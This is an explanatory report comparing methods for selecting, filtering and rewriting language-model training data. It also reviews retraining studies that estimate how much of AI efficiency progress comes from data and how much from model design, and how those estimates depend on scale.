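Uniform sampling had the lowest loss with equal compute. Neither selection method beat its validation loss in 12-hour runs on two other collections, one of books and Wikipedia articles and one of mixed text and code. Even when the time spent selecting batches wasn't counted, RHO-LOSS lowered the loss by only 0.02 and did worse on GLUE. Counting its scoring time would have made training take 5.3 times as long. Overhead was therefore only part of the problem, because the selected batches barely taught the model more than random ones. The experiments used one GPU for at most a day, so they don't rule out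 gains in much longer runs.

The learning-rate schedule can also bias a comparison against a selection method. Fan and Jaggi compared OPUS with uniform sampling after 28.8 GPU-hours, when the uniform run had just finished its 256,000 steps. OPUS had done only about 39,000 steps of the same schedule, so its learning rate was still around 94% of its peak. Its loss was 3.63, against 3.52 for uniform sampling, but an OPUS run planned to end at 28.8 GPU-hours would probably have reached a lower loss. The comparison shows that their implementation of OPUS was slow, but not whether OPUS is worse than uniform sampling at equal compute.

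### Random subsets as competitors

When a developer has more data than it can train on, uniform sampling trains on a random subset of the pool, which takes no extra compute to choose and keeps the pool's natural mixture. Many scoring rules do worse than uniform sampling. On Clothing-1M, choosing photographs by high loss or by gradient size gave 65% and 64% accuracy, against 70% for uniform sampling. Mindermann and colleagues also tested selection-via-proxy, which uses a smaller model to pick a fixed subset before training. Across their datasets, it reached none of 18 accuracy targets, while uniform sampling reached 15 and RHO-LOSS reached all 18.

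Fan and Jaggi tested their own method, DAiSy, with a target drawn evenly from 16 topics in the training corpus. It chose documents that closely resembled a random sample, and loss on web text was slightly higher than with uniform sampling, by 0.01 to 0.03. Selection helps little when the target resembles the corpus, so a gain over random choice usually means that the developer wants the model to be good at something the corpus under-represents.

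### Whether noisy data rescues the method

Defenders of selection reply that it helps more on noisy web-scale data because clean benchmarks contain little to discard. Mindermann and colleagues tested this by mislabeling 10% of the examples in three small image datasets. The reduction in epochs rose from 2.0-fold to 2.3-fold on CIFAR-10 and from 1.7-fold to 1.8-fold on CIFAR-100, but fell from 2.6-fold to 2.2-fold on CINIC-10. The comparison is rough because they set lower accuracy targets for the noisy versions. With ten candidates per chosen example, an iteration takes about four times the usual compute even with stored reference losses, so all six runs used more FLOPs than uniform sampling.

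Results on larger datasets partly support the reply. Evans and colleagues trained a reference model on LTIP, a cleaner set of 312 million image-text pairs, and used it to select data for two learners. The learner trained on noisy ALIGN needed 48% fewer iterations to match uniform sampling on ImageNet, while the one trained on LTIP needed 16% fewer. When the reference model was trained on ALIGN instead, the saving on ALIGN fell to 23%. Selection therefore gains the most from a noisy pool when the developer has cleaner data for training the reference model.

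Noisy data alone isn't enough for RHO-LOSS to help. C4 is web text with well-known quality problems, and RHO-LOSS underperformed there. About 20% of the labels in JFT-300M are wrong, and RHO-LOSS saved no iterations on it. On ALIGN it needed 48% fewer iterations, but that 1.9-fold reduction saves compute overall only when scoring takes very little. The 18-fold result on Clothing-1M is still the strongest evidence for the reply, but it comes from a 14-category task with a target close to the baseline's ceiling.

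### What to hold equal

A fair comparison gives every method the same total compute budget, measured in FLOPs or in hours on a reference machine. The budget covers all computation, including scoring, embeddings and the training of reference models. If several runs will share a reference model, the report should state how many. Each method trains until the budget runs out, with a learning rate that reaches its minimum at that point. Baselines need as much tuning as the new method. Experiments should also compare methods at several budgets, because a speed-up measured near the baseline's best performance can be many times larger than one measured earlier in training.

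The methods also need equal access to data. If selection uses a clean reference set, the baseline should be allowed to train on that set or to filter the pool with it, as the FineWeb-Edu baseline does. The benefit of selection can also depend on the size of the pool. At its strictest setting, DAiSy selects 33.6 billion tokens from more than 2 trillion. When Fan and Jaggi cut the pool to 10 billion tokens, the benefit shrank considerably. Versions that adapted slowly kept repeating a narrow set of documents until the model overfitted.

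Researchers should test models on tasks outside the selection target, since a method can improve benchmark answers while making the model worse at general text. They also need to repeat runs with different random seeds. In the 24-hour test by Kaddour and colleagues, the baseline's GLUE score had a standard deviation of 1.1 points over three runs, more than twice its lead over either selection method. Fan and Jaggi ran each setting once. Their largest gains are probably too big to be chance, but the 0.9-point lead over the FineWeb-Edu filter is the best of several settings and could easily be smaller in a second run.

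## Experiments with filtering data before training

Filtering a corpus before training avoids most of the overhead that cancelled the savings of many online methods. The developer scores each page once, usually with a small model, and can reuse the filtered corpus in every later run. Filtering is also easy to test fairly, because researchers can train the same model on two corpora with the same compute. In such tests, good general-purpose filters roughly halve the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score, compared with text cleaned only by simple rules, and filters aimed at the benchmarks cut it almost fivefold.

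### Turning web pages into training text

Most language-model corpora start with Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots that goes back to 2007. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, built a corpus called FineWeb from 96 of these snapshots. They tested each step by training models of 1.7 billion parameters that differed only in their data. The pipeline runs as follows:

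1. A program extracts the text from each page's HTML. The archive also supplies ready-made text, but this keeps menus and other clutter, and models trained on it did worse.
2. Basic filters drop adult sites, pages that don't look like English and pages full of repetition, which leaves 36 trillion tokens.
3. Deduplication removes near-copies within each snapshot, which leaves 20 trillion.
4. Further rules remove cookie notices, placeholder text and pages where few lines end in punctuation. The 15 trillion tokens that remain are FineWeb.

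Comparing every pair of pages for near-copies would take far too long, so the third step uses a method called MinHash. The program lists every run of five consecutive words on a page. Each of 112 hash functions turns every run into a number and keeps the smallest. If s is the number of runs two pages share, divided by the number of distinct runs on either, the pages agree on any one of these smallest numbers with probability s. The program puts the 112 numbers into 14 groups of eight and treats two pages as duplicates if they agree on a whole group, which happens with probability

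1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

That is about 5% for pages with half their runs in common, 77% at three quarters and almost 100% at nine tenths.

Deduplication can remove useful text. When Penedo and colleagues removed near-copies across all the snapshots, starting from the newest, only 4 trillion tokens remained, and models trained on them did little better than models trained on the text with duplicates included. In one snapshot from 2013, a model trained on the 90% of text that the procedure removed did better than one trained on the 10% it kept. A plausible reason is that good pages stay online and appear in many snapshots, while much of the text that appears only once is advertising and lists of keywords.

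Developers often mix in other sources as a last step. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested a blend of two thirds web text and one third Wikipedia, books, code, scientific papers and question-and-answer pages. They scored models with Core, an average over 22 tasks on which random guessing earns 0 and perfect answers earn 100. The blend raised the score for C4, an early web corpus, from 23.7 to 25.9, but lowered it for their own best-filtered corpus from 31.1 to 29.9. Core mostly tests language understanding, however, and they added code and mathematics data for their final model, which was meant to handle both.

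### A classifier that scores pages

Rules can catch spam, but they can't tell a clear explanation from a muddled one. Developers therefore train a classifier to rate pages. FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, is a well-documented example, which Penedo and colleagues made in four steps:

1. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large language model from Meta, rated 460,000 random FineWeb pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. The instructions stressed school-level knowledge, so that the model wouldn't favour research abstracts.
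2. An existing model with 110 million parameters computed an embedding of each page.
3. The researchers fitted a linear formula that predicts the rating from the embedding. They used 410,000 of the pages to fit it and the other 50,000 to check it.
4. They ran the formula on all 15 trillion tokens, rounded the scores and kept pages that scored 3 or more.

On the 50,000 pages used to check it, the classifier reached an F1 score of 82%. F1 combines precision, the share of pages the classifier kept that Llama had also rated 3 or more, with recall, the share of pages Llama rated 3 or more that the classifier kept. The threshold has a large effect on how much text remains. *GneissWeb* (2025) gives the size of a looser version that keeps pages scoring 2 or more.

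| Stage | Tokens left | Share of text after basic filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Basic filtering | 36 trillion | 100% |
| Deduplication within snapshots | 20 trillion | 56% |
| Further rules (FineWeb) | 15 trillion | 42% |
| Classifier score of 2 or more | 5.4 trillion | 15% |
| Classifier score of 3 or more (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 trillion | 3.6% |

Scoring FineWeb took 6,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. *Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a 1-billion-parameter model on 380 billion tokens took 4,600 hours, so filtering the corpus for one small run would use more compute than it saved. The filtering compute is tiny relative to a large run, or when shared among the many groups that download the finished corpus. Simpler classifiers reduce it further. fastText, which learns from words and short word sequences, can process the same 15 trillion tokens in about 1,000 hours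 on a machine with 80 ordinary processors and no GPU. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) describes a filter whose most demanding step, running several Llama models over 600 million tokens, took 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or about 25 H100 hours.

### Changing only the corpus

*DataComp-LM* set up the first large public contest in selecting training data. Entrants choose text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens and train a model on it using a fixed recipe. There are five scales, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters and 276 billion training tokens. Li and colleagues ran 416 baseline experiments.

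DataComp-LM first compared existing corpora by training models on 138 billion tokens from each. Its largest model scored 34.2 on the Core benchmark with C4, 35.0 with Dolma, 35.3 with RedPajama and 36.9 with RefinedWeb, which was filtered using only rules and deduplication. The paper then tested ways of filtering RefinedWeb further, training a smaller model on each result. Keeping the pages with the most incoming links lowered the score from 27.5 to 26.1, while asking a language model whether each page was helpful raised it to 28.6. Filtering with a fastText classifier scored highest, at 30.2.

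The classifier was trained on about 400,000 documents. Half were random RefinedWeb pages, and half were "good" examples taken from a set of instructions with answers and from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The largest model scored 41.0 when trained on pages this classifier selected, and 35.7 when the good examples were Wikipedia pages instead. Keeping the top 10% of pages worked better than keeping 15% or 20%. The filtered corpus, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens.

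Score differences convert roughly into compute multipliers. In later runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, doubling the number of tokens raised Core by 3.2 points on FineWeb-Edu and by 4.8 on DCLM-Baseline. At those rates, the 2.7-point gap between C4 and RefinedWeb corresponds to 1.5 to 1.8 times the compute, and the 4.1-point gain from the classifier to 1.8 to 2.4 times. The full gap between C4 and DCLM-Baseline corresponds to 2.7 to 4.4 times.

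Gundlach and colleagues attribute to *DataComp-LM* a claim that DCLM-Baseline gives a tenfold gain, and say that most older web corpora in the paper are within a factor of three of one another at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOPs. The gains that Li and colleagues highlight in the paper are somewhat smaller. Their model used 7 times less compute than Llama 2 7B and beat it by 5 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, but did worse on the average of all 53 tasks. A longer run used 6.6 times less compute than Llama 3 8B and scored slightly lower on MMLU (63.7% against 66.2%). Both comparisons change more than the corpus. Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter, at which point more text adds little.

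FineWeb-Edu also shows its largest gains on exam questions. Penedo and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens each and found that filtering with the classifier raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. A model trained on 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu matched the MMLU score of one trained on 300 billion tokens of Matrix, the next-best corpus on that exam. Only the data differed, so the multiplier is about 8, but only for MMLU and only relative to Matrix. On Core, FineWeb-Edu did worse than DCLM-Baseline even with twice as many tokens.

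*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), from researchers at Apple, gives the best-controlled estimate of a multiplier. The researchers trained 53 models per corpus at up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, fitted a curve to each set and read off the compute needed for equal accuracy on ten benchmarks. Their filter, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), ranks 10 million sample pages by similarity to each of more than 14,000 questions from the benchmarks' training sets. It scores each page by its highest rank, then trains a fastText classifier to find pages like the high-scoring ones in the rest of the pool. With 10% of the tokens kept, BETR had a multiplier of 4.7 over the pool without a classifier. Its multiplier over the DCLM-Baseline filter was 1.8 on one pool and 2.5 on another. Dividing these figures implies that the DCLM-Baseline filter is worth 1.9 to 2.6 times the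 compute, in line with the rougher estimate from Core.

Wang, Fu and colleagues at ModelBest, a Chinese model developer, and Tsinghua University built Ultra-FineWeb, a corpus of about 1 trillion English tokens. To choose examples of good text for training their classifier, they tested each candidate set on a 1-billion-parameter model that had almost finished training, rather than training a new model each time. They trained it on a final 10 billion tokens, 30% of them from the candidate set, and measured the improvement. Each test took about 110 GPU-hours instead of 1,200. After training on 100 billion tokens, a 1.2-billion-parameter model averaged 42.3% on nine benchmarks with FineWeb, 44.6% with FineWeb-Edu and 45.9% with Ultra-FineWeb. The researchers don't convert these gains to compute. They project that an 8-billion-parameter model would rise from 71% to 86% on MMLU if Ultra-FineWeb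 replaced the highest-quality part of its training mixture, but they extrapolate from models of at most 800 million parameters.

| Corpus or filter | Compared with | Compute multiplier | Same model and recipe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | C4 | 1.5–1.8× (estimated from scores) | Yes |
| DCLM-Baseline | Text filtered by rules | 1.8–2.6× (estimated) | Yes |
| DCLM-Baseline | FineWeb-Edu | More than 2× | Yes |
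| DCLM-Baseline | Llama 2 7B | 7× | No |
| DCLM-Baseline | Llama 3 8B | 6.6× | No |
| FineWeb-Edu | Matrix | 8×, on MMLU only | Yes |
| BETR | DCLM-Baseline | 1.8–2.5× | Yes |
| BETR | Text filtered by rules | 4.7× | Yes |
| Ultra-FineWeb | FineWeb | None given (3.6 points) | Yes |

### Rewritten and synthetic text

A developer can have a language model rewrite a badly written page instead of discarding it. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset has 6.3 trillion tokens, including 1.9 trillion that language models wrote by rephrasing web pages. Nvidia sorted the pages into quality tiers, then rephrased the lowest tier once and the highest in five styles, so that good material makes up more of the dataset.

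The Apple researchers' second pool, Nemotron-CC, includes rephrased text, so their results give a rough estimate of the gain from rephrasing. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens from each pool. Without a classifier, the average over the ten benchmarks was 64.9% for Nemotron-CC and 63.3% for a pool with no rephrased text. With the DCLM-Baseline filter the scores were 65.9% and 64.8%, and with BETR they were 67.5% and 66.5%. Nemotron-CC's lead of 1.0 to 1.6 points is about as much as the DCLM-Baseline filter added to the other pool. The gain from rephrasing alone could be smaller, because the pools also differ in deduplication and the researchers removed test questions only from the pool without rephrased text, as their method can't recognise a question in different words.

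Rewriting also takes far more compute than filtering. A model uses about four FLOPs per parameter to read and rewrite a token, compared with six to train on it. If a 70-billion-parameter model rewrote the text for a 7-billion-parameter learner, the rewriting would take almost seven times as much compute as one training pass. Rewriting is worthwhile only when the rewriter is small or when many runs share the text.

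*UltraX* (2026) describes a method in which a large model refines only a seed set of 2 million documents. About 85% of these are medium-quality web pages, 12% are web pages already passed through a quality filter and 3% come from high-quality sources. The developers then convert the large model's changes into editing functions and train a refinement model on them. Editing a page this way should take less compute than rewriting it in full, since the model needn't generate the unchanged text.

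### What a quality score measures

Studies compare corpora using benchmarks rather than training loss, because easily predicted text gives a low loss even if the model learns little from it. A corpus of near-identical product listings, for example, would have a very low loss but produce a poor model. The lowest achievable loss also differs between corpora. Benchmark results depend on which tests a study picks. BETR's multiplier over unfiltered text was 10.4 on easy science questions, 5.2 on MMLU and 1.8 on WinoGrande, a test of resolving pronouns. The Apple researchers suggest that filtering helps most when the relevant knowledge is concentrated in particular documents rather than spread through ordinary text.

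A filter developed with a few benchmarks in view may do worse on others. The version of BETR aimed at ten benchmarks came first on them, with 66.5% against 64.8% for DCLM-Baseline, but on 39 other benchmarks it came third, with 44.2% against 46.3%. A version aimed at the 39 did best on those and still slightly beat DCLM-Baseline on the ten. Most filter makers do similar tuning less openly, by trying several recipes and keeping whichever scores best. Test questions copied into the training data seem to matter less. When Li and colleagues deleted passages that overlapped with MMLU, the score didn't fall.

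Commercial interest can push in the same direction, because a company that sells curation benefits from a large multiplier. No such company produced any of the corpora in the table, although one of *DataComp-LM*'s many authors was affiliated with DatologyAI, which sells data curation.

Classifiers also respond to style, so rewriting a corpus can raise its quality score without adding information. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the content unchanged. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. At a threshold of 3, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages passed only after rewriting, depending on which of three classifiers scored them. Some of the error comes from the labels used to train such classifiers. Human annotators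 rated 100 pages an average of 0.77 points lower than the Llama model that produces those labels, though the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting.

Apple's *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* found that stricter filtering with such classifiers generally raised benchmark accuracy, but beyond some point it worsened the model's loss on the good examples themselves, in some cases making it worse than with no filter. The reason is that an ideal classifier gives a page a score of r/(1 + r), where r is how common that kind of page is among the good examples divided by how common it is on the web. For example, if how-to guides make up 20% of the good examples and 10% of the web, they have r = 2 and score 0.67. If physics explanations make up 2% of the good examples and 0.1% of the web, they have r = 20 and score 0.95. A strict filter would keep the physics and drop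 the guides, even though the good examples contain ten times as many guides. This happens to help on benchmarks because the pages least like ordinary web text tend to resemble exam questions.

### When a strict filter runs out of text

A filter that keeps a tenth of the web or less leaves too little text for the largest runs. BETR's top 10% of Nemotron-CC is 630 billion tokens, while developers of production models often train on more than 15 trillion. A trillion-parameter model needs about 20 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio. DCLM-Baseline would cover less than a fifth of that, so the model would need more than five passes over it, and Mohri and colleagues cite evidence that returns diminish after about four. A few repeats do little harm, however. In the Apple runs of 1.4 trillion tokens, the models must have seen the filtered Nemotron-CC text about twice, and the filter still helped.

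The ranking of two corpora can also change during training. Wang, Fu and colleagues found that after 8 billion training tokens, FineWeb-Edu scored higher than FineWeb on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. After 380 billion tokens, FineWeb led on HellaSwag and two other benchmarks. Li and colleagues found more stability across model sizes. The scores of ten curation methods with a 1.4-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.96 with their scores at 6.9 billion parameters.

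Looser filters can help large runs, because the best share of data to keep rises with compute. Large models can even learn from damaged text. Mohri and colleagues added documents with shuffled words to a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. A 15-million-parameter model got worse, but after about 11 billion training tokens a 330-million-parameter model did better with the shuffled documents than without them, unless they outnumbered the originals eight to one. A shuffled sentence about Paris still links "Paris" with "France", and a model with enough parameters can use that link while keeping shuffled text separate from normal text.

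The filters' multipliers may therefore shrink as training runs grow. The largest run in the Apple comparison used 6 × 10²² FLOPs. Mohri and colleagues estimate that frontier pretraining uses about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 8,000 times as much, and no published experiment has compared filters at that scale.

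## Experiments that retrain old recipes to find where the gains came from

Tests of data filters change only the training corpus, so they can't show how much of several years' progress came from better data and how much from better models. To measure that, researchers have retrained old recipes alongside new ones at equal compute. Since 2019, better data seems to have saved more compute than better model design, at least in small runs. Over a longer period, the largest gain came from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, though estimates of that gain depend heavily on the assumed size of the training run.

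### Seven model recipes and seven corpora

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that forecasters should count compute, algorithms and data separately, because much of what they call algorithmic progress is better data. Millidge gave the example of Qwen3, a Chinese model that performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having almost the same architecture and training set-up. Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, and Llama 2 mostly on loosely filtered web pages. To measure the effect of better data, Millidge proposed using a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe to train models on data from each of those years, with equal compute.

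Patel and Han ran a larger version of this test and published the results on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public corpus. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. They differ in the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule, how the network represents word order, and the normalisation that keeps its internal numbers in a stable range. The corpora run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to Ultra-FineWeb.

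The researchers trained models at five budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOPs and looked for the best model size at each. They scored the models on OLMES, an average of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, switching from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 corpus had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and switching from the 2019 model recipe to the 2025 recipe had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much.

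The new recipe and new corpus together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 11 to 20. This is much less than 44, the product of the two gains measured separately. If the joint gain is divided in proportion to the logarithms of the separate gains, data accounts for about 5.9-fold and model design for about 2.5-fold.

This looks odd beside another of their results. Across all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the sum of a recipe effect and a corpus effect explained 88% of the variance in scores, so the two hardly interact. But when gains in score add, the compute savings multiply only if every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Suppose that each of the first two halvings of a model's compute lowers its score by 2 points and each later halving lowers it by 4. A data gain of 4 points then offsets two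 halvings, a fourfold saving, and a model gain of 2 points offsets one, a twofold saving. The combined 6 points offset only two and a half halvings, a 5.7-fold saving instead of eightfold. Noise could also explain part of the discrepancy, because each combination had only one run.

The corpora did not improve every year. The Pile, a mixture of 22 sources including scientific papers, code and legal opinions, scored far below OpenWebText, probably because little of that material helps with multiple-choice questions in plain English. The 12-fold figure therefore measures progress on that kind of question. Patel and Han also warn that the uncertainty on the model side is larger than their error bars, since they tuned little beyond the learning rate.

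### Why the data gain may not hold in larger runs

Patel and Han suggest that data might matter less at the frontier because, as in the filtering experiments, large models can learn from junk text that would hurt small ones, and strict filters leave too little text for a large run. Developers make this shortage worse by training far past the Chinchilla ratio, by up to a hundredfold according to Patel and Han, because a smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to serve.

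Mohri and colleagues predict that unfiltered text will beat filtered text only from about 10³⁰ FLOPs. This supports the direction of this argument but suggests a slow decline, since they cite a forecast that the largest runs will reach 10²⁹ FLOPs by 2030.

The gain over OpenWebText in particular would probably grow with scale. At the Chinchilla ratio, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOPs needs about 6 billion tokens, so OpenWebText was big enough for the experiment. A run of 10²³ FLOPs needs 577 billion tokens, or 64 passes over OpenWebText. At that scale, newer corpora would do better because of their size alone, even if careful filtering mattered less.

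Small runs probably understate the gains from model design. Much of that work let developers train larger models, use longer contexts or spread a run over more chips without training becoming unstable. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the older recipes are mostly stable, so fixing instability saves little or no compute.

### Undoing the Transformer's improvements

Gundlach and colleagues took the opposite approach, keeping the data fixed and changing the model. They ran ablation experiments on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, removing or replacing one component at a time, retuning the learning rate, and comparing the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The paper first appeared in November 2025, and the figures here come from the latest version, revised in 2026.

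| Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer's computation instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, the common optimiser, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding instead of the original sinusoidal kind | 1.44× |
| The SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
| Different learning-rate schedules | Less than 1.05× |

They then built a "retro" Transformer with 2017-style choices for the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured figure was only 1.33. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with a predicted 21.7 times.

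They attribute this to the parts of a recipe adapting to one another. They compare the test to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. Swapping one old component into a new design therefore exaggerates the contribution of the new component it replaces. Patel and Han's joint gain was also smaller than the product of the separate gains, so studies that multiply separately measured improvements will tend to overstate progress.

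The size of the shortfall is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues used smooth curves fitted to many runs, but individual training curves would have given gains of 2.7-fold over the retro Transformer and 5.9-fold over the LSTM. All of these models are also very weak. At a loss of 5.3, a model typically assigns a probability of 0.5% to the correct token, so the ablations can't show whether the same components matter more or less in a useful model.

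### Gains that grow with the size of the run

To test the effect of scale, the researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 20 million and 29 million parameters, on text from C4. They assumed a floor of 1.9 on the loss and fitted

excess loss = A × C^−α

to the best runs. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two Transformers have nearly parallel curves, so the changes since 2017 give about the same multiplier at every scale. The LSTM's curve is flatter, so the retro Transformer's advantage over it rises as C^0.33 and roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. At the scale of 2017 runs, the fitted curves put the modern Transformer's advantage at about 77-fold.

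The switch from Kaplan's proportions to Chinchilla's also saves more compute in larger runs. The researchers calculated this gain instead of measuring it, by assuming the original Chinchilla formula is correct and using it to work out the loss of a model that follows Kaplan's advice. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, Kaplan's rule gives a model of 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, and Chinchilla's gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. A run that follows Chinchilla's rule can match the Kaplan model's loss with 3.7 times less compute. The gain is only 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOPs but almost 18-fold at 10²⁴. These figures assume that developers followed each rule while it was current, which is unclear for many models.

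Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, which they take as the typical size of a notable run in 2023.

| Change | Compute multiplier at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer with Kaplan's proportions | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's proportions to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |
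| Combined | About 3,360× | 100% |

Two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. Mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token, is counted as a 2-fold gain. That figure comes from earlier studies rather than the experiments themselves, so the share of scale-dependent changes may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study with a 7-fold gain from mixture-of-experts at 10²² FLOPs and another with a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOPs. In both, the gain rises with compute.

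An earlier study used published models to estimate a 22,000-fold gain, 6.5 times the 3,360-fold total. Readers of Millidge's post took a similar gap in the paper's first version as an upper limit on data's contribution. A co-author replied that the paper makes no such claim. The paper compares training loss on a fixed corpus, so it leaves out most of the effect of better data on task performance.

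The gap between the two retraining studies is smaller than it looks from their totals. Patel and Han started from GPT-2, after the switch to Transformers, and worked at a scale where Kaplan's and Chinchilla's proportions do about equally well. Without the switch to Transformers and the move from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's proportions, Gundlach and colleagues are left with a 2.6-fold gain from model design, against 3.7-fold for Patel and Han. Epoch AI combines the two findings in *The least understood driver of AI progress* and suggests that most software progress may come from better data, and that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from scaling up a handful of older changes.

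### Extrapolating over five orders of magnitude

The scaling runs stop at around 10¹⁷ FLOPs, so the 3,360-fold total relies on extending the curves to about 100,000 times more compute than the experiments used. Over that distance, small errors in slope cause large errors in the total. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in each direction. When they fixed the curves to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they kept the fitted coefficient A and changed only the exponent, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The first range fairly reflects what the experiments can support. The second is unrealistically wide because changing only the exponent also changes the predictions inside the measured region.

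The estimated total gain has also changed between versions of the paper, from 6,930-fold in the version Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026 to about half that in the current one. The share due to scale-dependent changes stayed near 90%, however, and the two large changes made up most of the gain in every sensitivity test.

The fitted exponents have very narrow error bars, but these leave out the larger uncertainty about how well each model was tuned. Researchers needed years to find the best proportions for Transformers, and very few have studied how to scale LSTMs. Switching off dropout, a standard technique that randomly disables parts of a network in training, cut one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. More such tuning could steepen the LSTM's curve and shrink the Transformer's advantage at large scale. Estimates of the Transformer's exponent also differ. Another careful study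 found values between 0.092 and 0.106, while the original Chinchilla paper found 0.154 with different data and a different tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens.

Independent work supports the same conclusion without the extrapolation. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers couldn't simply have scaled them up from small versions.

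### How the baseline sets the growth rate

Because some gains grow with scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and never improves the recipe, while the compute for each run grows 4.1-fold a year, the trend for notable models. Measured against an LSTM, the developer's efficiency rises 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM widens as the runs grow. The recipe's advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold, so against that baseline efficiency grows 0% a year. Both rates are correct, but the 63% comes from buying more compute, not from new ideas.

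The historical gain is smaller for a developer with a small, fixed compute budget. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold they attribute to hardware over ten years. Using figures from an earlier version of the paper, Forethought reports a gain of 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 when compute grows as it did in real training runs, and 155-fold when compute is held at 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Most of the 155-fold gain still comes from the switch from LSTMs.

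These findings matter for the debate over a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster while the supply of chips barely grows. If past gains needed ever-larger runs, they would slow down once runs stopped growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees but expects the effect on companies' own figures to be small, because they probably compare each new recipe with last year's and not with a decade-old one. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers:

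1. A company trains its 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOPs and its 2026 model, with better algorithms, with 3 × 10²⁵.
2. From the scaling curve of the 2025 algorithms, it works out that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOPs to match the 2026 model. It reports a gain of about 3.3-fold.
3. To remove the effect of the larger run, it would train the 2026 algorithms with only 10²⁵ FLOPs. If the 2025 algorithms need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

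The measured exponents allow a rough check on the size of this distortion. If every change made in a year depended on scale as much as the switch from LSTMs did, a threefold larger run would inflate the measured gain about 1.4-fold, close to the 1.3-fold in Davidson's example. With compute growing fivefold a year, the gain would be inflated about 1.7-fold. The distortion doesn't accumulate as it does in the LSTM comparison, because the baseline is updated every year, and a recipe that never changed would show no gain. However, Davidson is guessing at how companies measure progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

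### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, measures software progress more cleanly because it holds the other factors fixed. Entrants train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb text as fast as possible, on one machine with eight H100 chips. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest's documentation, they may change almost anything except the stream of training and test tokens. The baseline, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), took 45 minutes.

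METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by March 2026, which together cut the time to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds), a 31-fold speed-up. By June, a further record from research on using AI to improve AI had cut it to 77.34 seconds, according to a post listed on Backlist (2026).

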